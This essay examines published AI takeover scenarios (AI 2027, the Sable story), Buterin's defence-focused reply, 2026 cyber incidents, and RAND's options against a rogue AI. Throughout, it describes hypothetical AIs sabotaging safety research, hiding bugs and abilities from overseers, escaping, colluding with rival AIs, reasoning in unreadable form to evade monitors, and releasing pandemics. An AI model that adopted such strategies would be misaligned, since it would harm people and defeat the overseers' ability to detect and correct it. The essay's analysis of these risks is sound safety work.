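In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a superintelligence exterminates humanity in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his reply, *My response to AI 2027* (2025), on the objection that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Yet the scenario also expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings.

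He concludes that cleaner air, rapid detection of infections and stronger immunity would make it unlikely that an AI could win a sudden, complete victory with a biological attack. He estimates that these measures together could cut the spread of airborne diseases 10- to 20-fold, enough to stop even measles. He doesn't expect people to come through such a conflict unharmed, but he thinks a high probability of even partial failure could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it has a lot to lose. Deterrence would work less well on an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon.

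Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most specialists. He expects developers to eventually use AI to find all the serious bugs in important software before they release it. He supports this by extrapolating a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code. This is weak evidence, because an AI research tool compiled the figures and they assume top-quality security techniques, which a lot of software doesn't get.

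Buterin's better argument uses the scenario's own assumptions. AI 2027 describes 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If they can't write code without serious vulnerabilities, Buterin says, superintelligence must be much less powerful than the scenario supposes. That is a good reason to think secure code is possible. But in the scenario those copies turn out to be the enemy, so the defenders would need to get secure code from someone else.

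To protect people against persuasion, Buterin wants them to have AIs that run on their own devices, are loyal to them and warn them about manipulation. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have an adviser that was only slightly less capable. Buterin doubts that everyone would have such an adviser in time, but he thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions, many of whom already consult several AIs.

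All of this fails if the hostile AI controls the police and armed forces everywhere, can disable every country's defences at once by hacking, or can convince people that they don't need defences. Buterin thinks the first depends on choices governments have yet to make, such as whether to buy all their security systems from one company. He also admits that many of his measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, and calls his arguments speculative.

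He does agree with the pessimists that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead of everyone else. He therefore opposes racing to build a single dominant AI, even a well-intentioned one, and wants capable AI spread widely enough that others can keep up. He would still prefer superintelligence to arrive later, to leave more time to build defences.

### A secure power grid is not an army

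Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 project, accepted that the United States could build up its industry and armed forces in a way that would let it withstand its own AIs if they turned out to be hostile. He didn't think it would do so, partly because the precautions would slow it down in its race with China. By that point in the scenario, the government has long since decided that its AIs are on its side, and everything it has seen since seems to confirm this. The AIs are also superhuman at politics and would steer the government away from precautions that could stop them.

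Kokotajlo shifts the dispute from what technology allows to what governments would do with it. A government in a race would plausibly cut corners, but his last reason assumes a great deal. In the persuasion experiments of 2026, AI was about as persuasive as elite debaters once researchers limited it to human length and speed, which is far short of being able to steer a government.

Others who answered Buterin accepted that his measures might prevent a quick defeat, but doubted that they would win the war. France, for example, might secure its power grid against superintelligent hacking and still lose to a vast army of robots built in the United States and China. To avoid this, a government would have to divide its military among AIs from different developers. One respondent thought this was possible, since a government might want several suppliers anyway, but it wouldn't help if all the suppliers'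 AIs were hostile.

Kokotajlo also asked Buterin to write an alternative scenario in which the defenders survive, and asked another critic to try one of about five pages. It is usually the sceptics who demand a scenario from people who expect AI to win. Kokotajlo's request is reasonable, because a written scenario would show which defences have to be ready by when. But people who expect AI to win say that their own inability to write down how it would win doesn't count against their view, so they can't hold it against Buterin if he doesn't write a scenario.

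### Guards nobody can check

Buterin's defenders would rely on AI to find bugs in their software, watch for new diseases and tell them whom to believe. If that AI is itself hostile, it could report 99 bugs and hide one. The software would have fewer bugs than before, but the AI could still use the hidden one to attack the defenders.

One of the people who answered him thought that once AIs passed some level of capability, humans would probably be unable to judge which AIs were hostile or which technical proposals would leave humans in charge. Some researchers hope to solve this with debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. But the AIs may know things that the judge cannot find out, or make arguments so tangled that nobody can find the mistake.

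Someone else replied that some evidence of plotting would be easy to understand, such as an AI being caught trying to copy itself off its developer's computers. A careful AI might therefore choose only plans that another AI would struggle to explain to people, but giving up all the simpler plans would make its task harder.

People can also check some kinds of work without trusting whoever did it. Programmers can specify what a program must do, and an AI can then produce a mathematical proof that the program does it. A simple checking program can confirm every step of the proof, even if a hostile AI wrote it. The specification could still be wrong, and Buterin expects some bugs to survive because human intentions are hard to state exactly, but this gives him a partial defense for computer security. He has no similar defense against persuasion, because nobody knows how to write a specification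 for good political advice.

### Familiar weaknesses

Attacks in autumn 2026 gave some real evidence about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported seeing more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were people using AI agents, often with cheap open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might not be.

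This is good news about the attackers of November 2026, but the NCSC could only assess attacks that somebody had noticed. The victims also hadn't followed the good practice that would have protected them. Thousands of organisations can lack a defence even when it is cheap and well known, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said attackers could now find and exploit such neglected weaknesses at scale.

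The NCSC sounded more worried a week later, after AISI published the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes it as calling them "a significant step up in cyber capability". The NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security fixes within hours. The models tested had taken over a hardened network, so the reassurance about familiar weaknesses may not apply to them. But the network lacked the latest updates and nobody was watching it, so the test doesn't show that good practice would have failed.

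Defenders find it harder to use AI than attackers do. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why in September, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacking agent can easily tell whether it has got in, but a defending agent often can't tell whether it has made anything safer. The defending agent also works on systems that people are using, and a bad fix can shut down a business as thoroughly as an attack can. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action, which slows the defence.

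Chismon's argument applies better to criminals than to an AI attempting a takeover. A criminal whose attack fails can usually try another target, but if an AI needed to stay hidden, one failed attack could expose it and end its takeover attempt. The AI also wouldn't get such a clear sign of success when trying to win over a government or keep control of a country.

Defenders are scarce partly because there are too few people to do the work. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some security firms could not keep up with the rise in attacks, though others disagreed that there was a problem. The NCSC hopes to automate more of the work with a planned system called Cyber Shield. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, its AI agents would find and fix weaknesses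 across government networks and critical infrastructure. The NCSC expects "significant delivery challenges", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. If Cyber Shield works, it will also put AI agents inside the systems a hostile AI would most like to control.

### The race to fix PHP

In October 2026, researchers running security audits with AI models from OpenAI and Google found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the flaws had existed for years and could have let an attacker take control of a server without a password. According to another article titled *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did.

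So far, events had matched Buterin's prediction that defenders would use AI to find the flaws first. But word leaked before everyone was ready. The PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October, and the US National Security Agency urged people to install them (Jacobson 2026, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*). Website operators around the world had to hurry, because many people feared that attackers with AI would attack before the fixes were installed. Some took their sites offline as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

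The shutdowns don't show that anyone had hacked those websites, as Popular AI points out. By December, Irei was asking whether the security industry had overreacted. That is hard to judge, because an emergency that was handled successfully can look exaggerated afterwards.

The PHP example supports Buterin's view that AI can help defenders find old flaws, but it also shows how much work remains after they find them. One team could write the fix, but a huge number of operators had to install it. If a million websites needed the fix and 99% of their operators installed it in time, 10,000 sites would still be vulnerable. Depending on the plan, a takeover might need only a few particular targets among those 10,000, or it might need far more.

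The researchers could also trust their AI to tell them what it had found. A hostile AI would have no reason to report such a flaw, so the defenders would need another AI at least as good at finding flaws, and they would need to run it first.

The balance may shift towards defenders once they have time to adapt. A commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI compares AI with the automated hacking tools that became widely available in the 2000s. Attackers used them, but serious defenders also used them in routine security tests. The commentary predicts a dangerous period in which AI exposes many weaknesses, followed by one in which defenders use it to fix them. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first chief executive, is less sure that this pattern will continue. According to Computer Weekly, he thinks computer attacks have so far caused harm but not catastrophe partly because anyone could normally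 turn advanced code to good uses that offset the bad ones, and that AI may change that.

Even if the old pattern holds, defenders would need to survive the dangerous period. Companies recovered from the hacking tools of the 2000s because those tools didn't improve themselves or interfere with the recovery. If AI keeps advancing quickly, a new dangerous period may also begin before the last one ends.

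### Would rival AIs stop it?

An AI that tried to take over might meet resistance from other AIs with different owners and goals. Buterin relies on this when he says that the second-strongest AI would help people defend themselves. The pessimists reply that AIs from different developers might all be hostile, and that these AIs might then do better by overthrowing humanity together and dividing the spoils than by fighting each other.

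One critic asked why AIs would side with each other instead of with people. A single AI that changed sides could inform on all the rest. People can also make more believable promises than plotting AIs, because people have courts and contracts and intend to keep them. An AI that plans to lie and break the law to gain power gives its partners little reason to trust it afterwards. The critic compared the plotters to revolutionaries, who often turn on one another after they win.

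One of the pessimists replied that the AIs wouldn't need to trust each other if they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. He conceded that a takeover would be meaningfully less likely if this proved very difficult. He also doubted that people would offer AIs enough to keep them from taking over. An AI with modest wants might accept a payment that a few individuals could provide, but one that always wanted more might hold out for a large share of everything humanity will ever have. He put the chance that people would offer that much below 50%, even if it would prevent a takeover. His opponent accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals and that humans might well not.

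The critic's case is strong while AIs are roughly as capable as people, because people would have something to offer and could understand an informer's evidence. It weakens as AIs become more capable than people. Resistance from a rival also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for people, because a hostile rival may stop the takeover only to carry out its own.

### Would it run out of chips?

One of Karnofsky's readers pointed out that an AI would need a great many robots to maintain itself without people. Replacing everyone who makes its chips would take far longer than breaking into a computer network, however clever the AI was.

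The usual reply is that people would build the robots themselves, since robots are profitable and useful to armies. In AI 2027, the United States and China do this before the AI turns on anybody. In that case, the AI's reliance on human supply chains would delay a takeover but not prevent it. The AI would also have to seem trustworthy until the robots were built, and nobody knows how long that would take. An AI that only wanted control could act sooner and leave people at work, but it would depend on workers who might sabotage it or go on strike.

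New technology could shorten the wait. Buterin expects a robot economy to be able to make far more things locally, without global supply chains. He thinks this would help defenders because a town could produce its own protective equipment. But a hostile AI with a few robots and a local factory would also depend less on the rest of the world.

### Would anybody notice in time?

People would probably have several chances to catch a takeover in progress. They might notice something while testing the AI, when it first got out, when it acquired money and computers, or when it began to build things. If five such checkpoints each stopped half of all attempts, independently of one another, the chance of getting past all of them would be

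0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03

But to keep up with an AI, people may have to use AI at every checkpoint. If copies of the same model watch all five, they will share its flaws, and the chance of getting through could be close to 50%. Using different models would help if they didn't collude.

People may also notice an attack without knowing who is behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They needed to find out who was responsible before they could shape an international response. A government that wrongly blamed a foreign state might retaliate against a country whose help it needed, while the AI continued its attack.

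Defenders who noticed an attack would then have to respond. The PHP case is mildly encouraging because operators shut down their own websites before anyone had shown that attackers were inside. But closing a website for a day does much less harm than closing a hospital system or a stock exchange, and the operators knew that a fix was coming. Officials who suspected an AI might have to act on weaker evidence, without knowing when they could switch their systems back on.

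### The options of last resort

Suppose every checkpoint fails and a hostile AI is already running on computers around the world. Vermeer (2025), who also worked on RAND's study of extinction risk, assessed three kinds of action the United States could then take at short notice, on its own and with global effect, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*.

| Option | Intended effect | Main problems |
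|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Damage the electronics the AI runs on | Uncertain effect on shielded equipment; enormous damage to power and other services; risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Shutting down the global internet | Stop the AI from spreading and coordinating | Too many alternative connections to cut them all; severe disruption to society |
| Specialised AI tools | Compete with the AI for computing power, or remove it | Nobody has built them; they might not work, or might themselves get out of control |

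Vermeer concluded that existing tools were unlikely to offer a reliable solution. The more drastic options would also damage the computers, communications and electricity that people would need for the rest of the conflict. A nuclear explosion meant for an AI could look to other governments like the start of a war. Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

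Vermeer thought the specialised AI tools looked more promising, but they brought back the problem of defenders that nobody can check. A defending AI with enough independence to beat the rogue one might also escape human control, whereas strict limits might leave it too weak to win. However, its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to gather computing power from machines it had broken into. Vermeer suggested that this large advantage might make up for the limits.

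These findings depend on a very bad starting position. Vermeer assumed the AI had already spread or was about to, and that it could keep functioning without human maintainers. He also left out deterrence, persuasion and local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those could work much better against an AI still in a few known places, and with advance planning many countries could use them at once. He therefore recommended that governments coordinate before a crisis, and put even more weight on preventing one.

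Another RAND paper presents a more hopeful view of whether practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure from a superintelligence. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that such safeguards, if they worked, would protect people from an AI used as a weapon by a criminal, a rogue state or a power-hungry company, as well as from one acting on its own. Aligning an AI with its owner's wishes can't prevent that kind of misuse, because the owner may be the attacker.

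## What do the published scenarios say, and where do critics stop believing them?

A government that had prepared might hold out against a hostile AI for some time. People who write takeover scenarios mostly assume that nobody has prepared, and that people misread the warning signs or carry on despite them. Their stories differ more over whether the AI steals power, earns it by being useful, or receives it from people who see no reason to refuse.

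### Sable

Sable is the AI in the middle chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its maker, a fictional company called Galvanic, has found a "parallel scaling law", which means that Sable thinks better the more machines it runs on at once. Galvanic sets it some very hard mathematical problems and runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video retelling, quotes the book's figures. Each chip produces a hundred "vectors" a second, a vector being a list of 16,384 numbers that does roughly the job of a word:

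100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹² vectors

If a vector counts as one English word, a person thinking at 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need about 14,000 years to think a trillion words.

During the run, Sable drifts into a way of thinking that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise, and starts to plan its escape. It solves some of the problems but avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because a proof would attract too much attention.

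*Book Review*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the rest. Sable gets a copy of itself out of the company, acquires money, computers and human helpers, and quietly holds back rival developers. It could kill everyone quite early, but then nobody would be left to maintain the data centres. It also puts off making itself much cleverer, since it isn't sure the improved version would share its goals. Instead it starts a pandemic that gives people cancer. Desperate for cures, people hand Sable enormous computing power and put AI to work throughout the economy. Everyone dies when it eventually has enough machinery to manage without people.

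According to Kelsey Piper's review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their story is one example, not a prediction, and that the cleverest entity around would have many ways to win.

### The race ending

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast. They wrote it one period at a time without aiming for a particular ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Humans lose in the scenario's "race" ending and stay in control in its other ending.

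In AI 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research. The scenario measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 4 in March 2027 and 50 that September, when OpenBrain makes about a year's worth of progress each week. AI 2027 doesn't assume that more thinking always brings proportionally more progress. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million programmers' worth of labour, but its research goes only four times faster because the AIs still have to wait for experiments.

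By September, an AI called Agent-4 has goals that conflict with its makers'. An older AI finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, partly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4.

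Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, and it is such a good adviser that politicians and generals keep giving it more to do. A Chinese AI gains influence in the same way. In 2029 the two AIs broker a peace treaty that replaces them both with a jointly designed successor. Humans allow robots to build factories that build more robots. In 2030 the successor decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases.

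Kokotajlo and colleagues want readers to argue with the story and promised prizes for the best alternatives. When they published, 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought the events they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

### Losing without a fight

MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025) is an essay with no characters or dates, and it presents one person's view rather than the institute's. "Takeover" in the title means a seizure of control by force, and the essay describes how people could lose control permanently without one.

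The author imagines two investment firms with equally good AIs. One firm has a team that studies every recommendation before acting on it. The other does whatever its AI recommends, and so makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more money. The author expects cautious organisations in most fields to lose out in the same way.

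Going back then becomes harder. Suppose a hospital starts using AI and saves 200 lives a week instead of 100. Anyone who then proposes removing the AI is proposing to let 100 more patients die every week. People could still switch everything off, but they would have to agree to do it together. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

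Edison's memorial is a poor guide to an emergency, because nobody's life depended on it. In spring 2020, many governments closed schools and much of their economies within weeks, but they could see hospitals filling up. They would have much less reason to act against an AI that had so far only made hospitals better.

| | Sable | Race ending | Losing without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AIs matter | One | One American and one Chinese, then their joint successor | Whichever works best, possibly several |
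| How fast they improve | A jump in one 16-hour run, then a deliberate wait | From superhuman programmer to superintelligence in nine months | Gradually, perhaps faster and faster |
| New technology | A new way to train AI; later, automated factories or nanotechnology | AIs that think in a form people can't read; a robot economy | Only more capable AI |
| What people notice | Hacking and a plague, which they blame on something else | Signs of sabotage, which they debate and then set aside | Their growing dependence, which mostly suits them |
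| What the story is for | To illustrate one way of losing | To forecast, and to provoke better forecasts | To show that "we can just shut it down" is wishful thinking |

The essay gives a critic the fewest steps to reject, partly because it leaves many out, including how an AI would come to have harmful goals or build an independent base.

### Why is there only one Sable?

In his 2024 Understanding AI article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls *The Imitation Game*, in which Alan Turing and about half a dozen mathematicians break the German codes. Thousands of people actually worked at Bletchley Park. Filmmakers like a single hero or villain with unique powers, and Lee thinks the lone superintelligence in stories of AI doom comes from the same habit. He expects companies to sell access to their best AI, so anyone threatened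 by one copy could ask another for help.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in If Anyone Builds It's *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*. One of their reasons is that they think it is realistic. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top human at Go, had no equal when it appeared, and neither did ChatGPT. Rivals may have been close behind, but a small difference can have a large effect. They compare two nuclear chain reactions, one in which each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average and one in which it produces 1.02. If each starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after a hundred rounds there are

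1,000 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 130 and 1,000 × 1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7,200

A reaction can die out below a threshold and explode above it. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that AI has a similar threshold, like the one they think lay between chimpanzees and humans, and that one AI will cross it first.

The other reason is that one AI is easier to write about. A story with many AIs would need "unnecessary details about factions of AI and their internal politics", and they doubt it would end very differently.

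The neutron example shows what a threshold could do, but it isn't evidence that AI has one. AlphaGo and ChatGPT are also examples of leads that didn't last. Sable's lead has to last through a pandemic and the construction of a whole industry, which is presumably why the scenario includes Sable sabotaging its competitors.

*AI 2027* tests the claim that the number of AIs doesn't matter much, because it includes a serious rival and humanity loses anyway. Buterin's complaint that everyone else's defences hardly improve still applies to it. The rival AIs need a way to trust each other, so they design a successor that is bound to honour their peace treaty, and each watches the other being replaced by it. This only works if they have learned how to make an AI reliably keep to a set of goals, which humans in the story never manage. A reader who accepts the treaty therefore also has to accept that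 the AIs solve the alignment problem within about two years.

### The jump

Alexander stops believing the Sable scenario when it introduces the parallel scaling law. As far as he knows, nothing like it exists, and he calls it a "deus ex machina". Without it, he would expect many competing AIs to improve gradually over several years, giving people time to study the dangerous ones. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should defend that claim at length, because it is their main disagreement with more moderate people. If they don't think it's likely, he wonders why they included it.

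He also finds the story needlessly dramatic, since each twist gives readers another chance to decide that it sounds crazy. He suspects it was written to answer critics from 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to connect a powerful AI to the internet or a factory. Companies now do this without hesitation, so an AI doesn't need hacking and plagues to gain power.

Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is comparing the book with his own work, which he praises as boring. Most of *AI 2027* is boring in that sense, but it also includes insect-sized drones that poison soldiers and robots that scan the brains of the dead.

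Piper accepts the part of the argument that most people find hardest, that a superintelligence with long-term plans would beat us. She compares human schemes for containing one to five-year-olds planning to raid the biscuits. A child hides the glue but forgets about the glue on his hands, because he doesn't know what an adult will notice. She doubts that anyone will build such an AI soon. She thinks developers might produce one that is superhuman at answering questions but has no other goals, and she found the weakest part of the book to be the idea that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight. Her objection is therefore to how the story begins, and it gives no reason to think people could defeat Sable once it existed.

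Lee similarly argued in a 2024 essay that engineering projects rarely have the turning points that films need. He noted that Meta credited or thanked 736 people for its Llama 3.1 models, up from about 170 for Llama 2, even though AI was doing more and more of the work. He expected AI to be writing 80% to 95% of the code for new models within a few years, without any single moment at which it took over. He was right about the code, most of which AI was writing at the leading developers by late 2026.

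That objection works better against Sable than against *AI 2027*, where AI takes over the research bit by bit during 2026 and 2027. The pace is still very fast, but other writers have imagined equally fast takeovers, including Joshua Clymer in another 2025 story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*.

### Would nobody suspect?

Jakub Kraus, who writes about AI policy, objects mainly to how the humans behave. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) points out that Sable's makers do no real safety testing on an AI that can prove the Riemann hypothesis, that hundreds of companies adopt it just as uncritically, and that there is no meaningful regulation. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's hacking but blame human criminals, and the plague lasts for years without anybody suspecting AI. Kraus considers all this unrealistic already, and much less plausible in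 a world with AIs as capable as Sable.

Galvanic takes some precautions. It trains Sable not to escape, using half a dozen methods that all worked on earlier models, but they fail because Sable no longer thinks the way those models did. Alexander jokes about how competent the company is. But Kraus's criticism covers more than Galvanic. The company, its customers, several governments and every doctor treating the plague would all have to miss the same explanation for nobody to suspect anything.

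He also reads the plot as a list of things to fix. Developers could take it seriously when an AI starts thinking in a language nobody understands, make their models harder to steal, and have cheap AIs read everything a more powerful one writes. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some public alarm, but reply that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says that assessing such a sweeping claim would take another book.

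*AI 2027* answers this objection better, because people in it do notice. Researchers collect the evidence, newspapers print it, and foreign leaders demand a pause. The outcome then depends on the 6–4 vote. The scenario evidently treats that vote as one that could go either way, since the ending in which humans stay in control starts from the same meeting.

The vote is close because the evidence is ambiguous, and the evidence is ambiguous partly because Agent-4 thinks in lists of numbers instead of words. AI 2027 calls this private language "neuralese". It concedes that if AIs of that period still reasoned in mostly honest English, people would find it much easier to spot a hostile one, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Sable also thinks in lists of numbers. In both stories, a design change that the developers made to improve performance helps the AI escape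 detection.

### From knowing to making

Lee accepts that superhuman AI is coming but not that it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. His 2025 review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, uses one of the book's arguments against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AIs rather than craft them, so nobody, however clever, can predict what an AI will want. But they also guess that a superintelligence could master the workings of DNA within a week and then design new forms of life. Lee thinks that living things are at least as complicated as AIs, so a superintelligence would have to experiment on them, slowly and with many failures, as people do.

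He adds that intelligence has not usually brought people power. Turing and Enrico Fermi helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Churchill and Roosevelt stayed in charge, because only governments had the resources to turn the scientists' ideas into weapons.

Kraus reports the authors' answer on experiments, which is that a superintelligence would get far more out of existing data and simulations than people do, design its products with a wide margin for error, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus thinks this could save a lot of time but might still leave self-replicating microscopic machines a long way off, particularly for an AI only somewhat better than people.

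A critic of takeover scenarios in general reached a similar conclusion and put it more strongly. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching increase in the rate of progress. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to full production, and much of that time was spent on testing and manufacturing rather than thought. One respondent replied that AIs would also exchange ideas much faster than people do, which may be true but wouldn't speed up the testing.

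*AI 2027* partly avoids the problem, because its AIs have the world's factories, workers and investors on their side. It points out that a car factory can produce its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robot economy might double in size in about that time. But the plot needs faster growth. The robot economy makes a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If it doubled once a year, it would be making two million a month at the end of 2029, far too few for it to cover large parts of the ocean by early 2030, as it does in the story. The doubling time therefore has to shrink to a small fraction of a year. *AI 2027* says that it could, and mentions insects and bacteria, which double in weeks or hours. Readers who agree with Lee about biology will probably stop believing the scenario at this point.

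The same general critic doubted that an AI could command people's loyalty, because Napoleon had a commanding presence and an AI would have only text and video. Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid relying on that kind of influence, since they aren't sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country. Their Agent-5 is instead very good at ordinary lobbying, for a policy that its listeners already favour. They say that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. The experiments of 2026 found AI at least that persuasive in a short text conversation, although they didn't test whether it could keep politicians' trust for months.

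### Sable in forty minutes

AI in Context is a video project of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It had 40 minutes to tell Sable's story and explain the rest of the book. It published a list of eight differences between its version and the original. It made seven of the changes at least partly for simplicity, and six at least partly to make Sable more like today's AI.

The video's Sable has no parallel scaling law, reasons in words, and runs as many separate copies rather than one enormous mind. It retrains itself directly, whereas the book's Sable has to influence how Galvanic will train it. The video also leaves out the Riemann hypothesis and the smaller Sables that the original creates to help it, and it simplifies the pandemic. AI in Context's point is that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough, and it says none of these changes is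 a criticism of the book's realism.

A general audience evidently wants a scenario with fewer steps and more familiar technology. That is reasonable, since viewers can judge an AI that resembles ChatGPT better than one that thinks in lists of 16,384 numbers. A story that works without the parallel scaling law also answers Alexander's objection to relying on it.

But the features the video dropped had a purpose in the plot. The scaling law explained how one AI could suddenly get so far ahead, and without it the jump needs another cause. The unreadable thoughts explained why Galvanic didn't catch Sable. Viewers can more easily believe in an AI that reasons in words, but by *AI 2027*'s reasoning it should also be easier to catch. The change makes the opening more plausible and the escape less so, though viewers are more likely to notice the first effect.

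The video's companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, lists further reading on seven topics under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" They include AIs that resist being shut down, AIs that realise someone is testing them, and a single training run that produced a great leap in ability. Only one topic, the biological risk from AI, concerns a means of harming people. The rest are about how an AI might improve or misbehave. So the page offers the most support for the early part of the story, and very little to a viewer who, like Lee, accepts that Sable might turn hostile but doubts that it could win.

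### How 2026 compares

Kokotajlo's group went back to its forecast early in the year. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantities it had predicted were changing at about 65% of the forecast pace. In the story, AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence between roughly January 2027 and January 2028, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes

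21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months

or from about December 2027 to July 2029. The LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* gives almost the same dates, but adds that the authors expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly in future, which would delay things further. Not everything was late. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the forecast.

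The grading covers only 2025, but later results on hacking suggest the scenario is about right or even slightly slow. In February 2027 of the story, OpenBrain's best AI is a little worse than the best human hackers. By December 2026, two real models had taken over AISI's hardened network in every run they completed. But AISI tested the real models and published the results, whereas in the story OpenBrain keeps its AI to itself, and months later AISI still doesn't know about that AI's successor. Developers may have stronger systems that they haven't shown anyone, but outsiders currently know much more than they do in the scenario.

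The public warning also came earlier than in the story, where OpenBrain's whistleblower goes to the press in October 2027. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but had no memo showing that a particular AI was plotting and was warning about systems that didn't exist yet. Alarm that comes before the evidence might leave governments better prepared, or it might leave people tired of warnings by the time any such evidence appears.

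The year's incidents partly support Kraus. When agents broke into systems or weakened their own monitoring, the developers eventually worked out that AI was responsible and said so, whereas in the Sable story nobody ever does. But it sometimes took the developers months, even though these agents made little effort to hide.

In November 2026, people used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Sable is tested on in the book. Sable can also plan an escape and a pandemic, and it keeps its ability secret. The real proof was public, and as far as anyone knows, no AI has tried to take over. This counts against using mathematical ability to measure how close a takeover is, since AI evidently reached that level without everything else Sable can do. It doesn't rule out an AI that hides other abilities, because people would see the same evidence if it hid them successfully.

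## Does adding detail make a scenario more convincing but less likely?

Every detail in a story like Sable's is another thing that has to come true. An AI that escapes, makes money and starts a pandemic has to do all three, so that can't be likelier than an AI that escapes and makes money, whatever it does next. This follows from the conjunction rule, which holds that several things all happening can never be likelier than any one of them alone:

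P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The rule applies whether or not A and B are connected, because B happens in every case where both happen.

Long stories lose probability quickly. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that they all work is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

A reader can find every step quite believable and therefore believe the ending, even though the probabilities they would give the steps imply that the whole story has only about a one in ten chance of happening.

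### Linda and the invasion of Poland

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the rule. In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate of 31 who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Those students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how likely it was.

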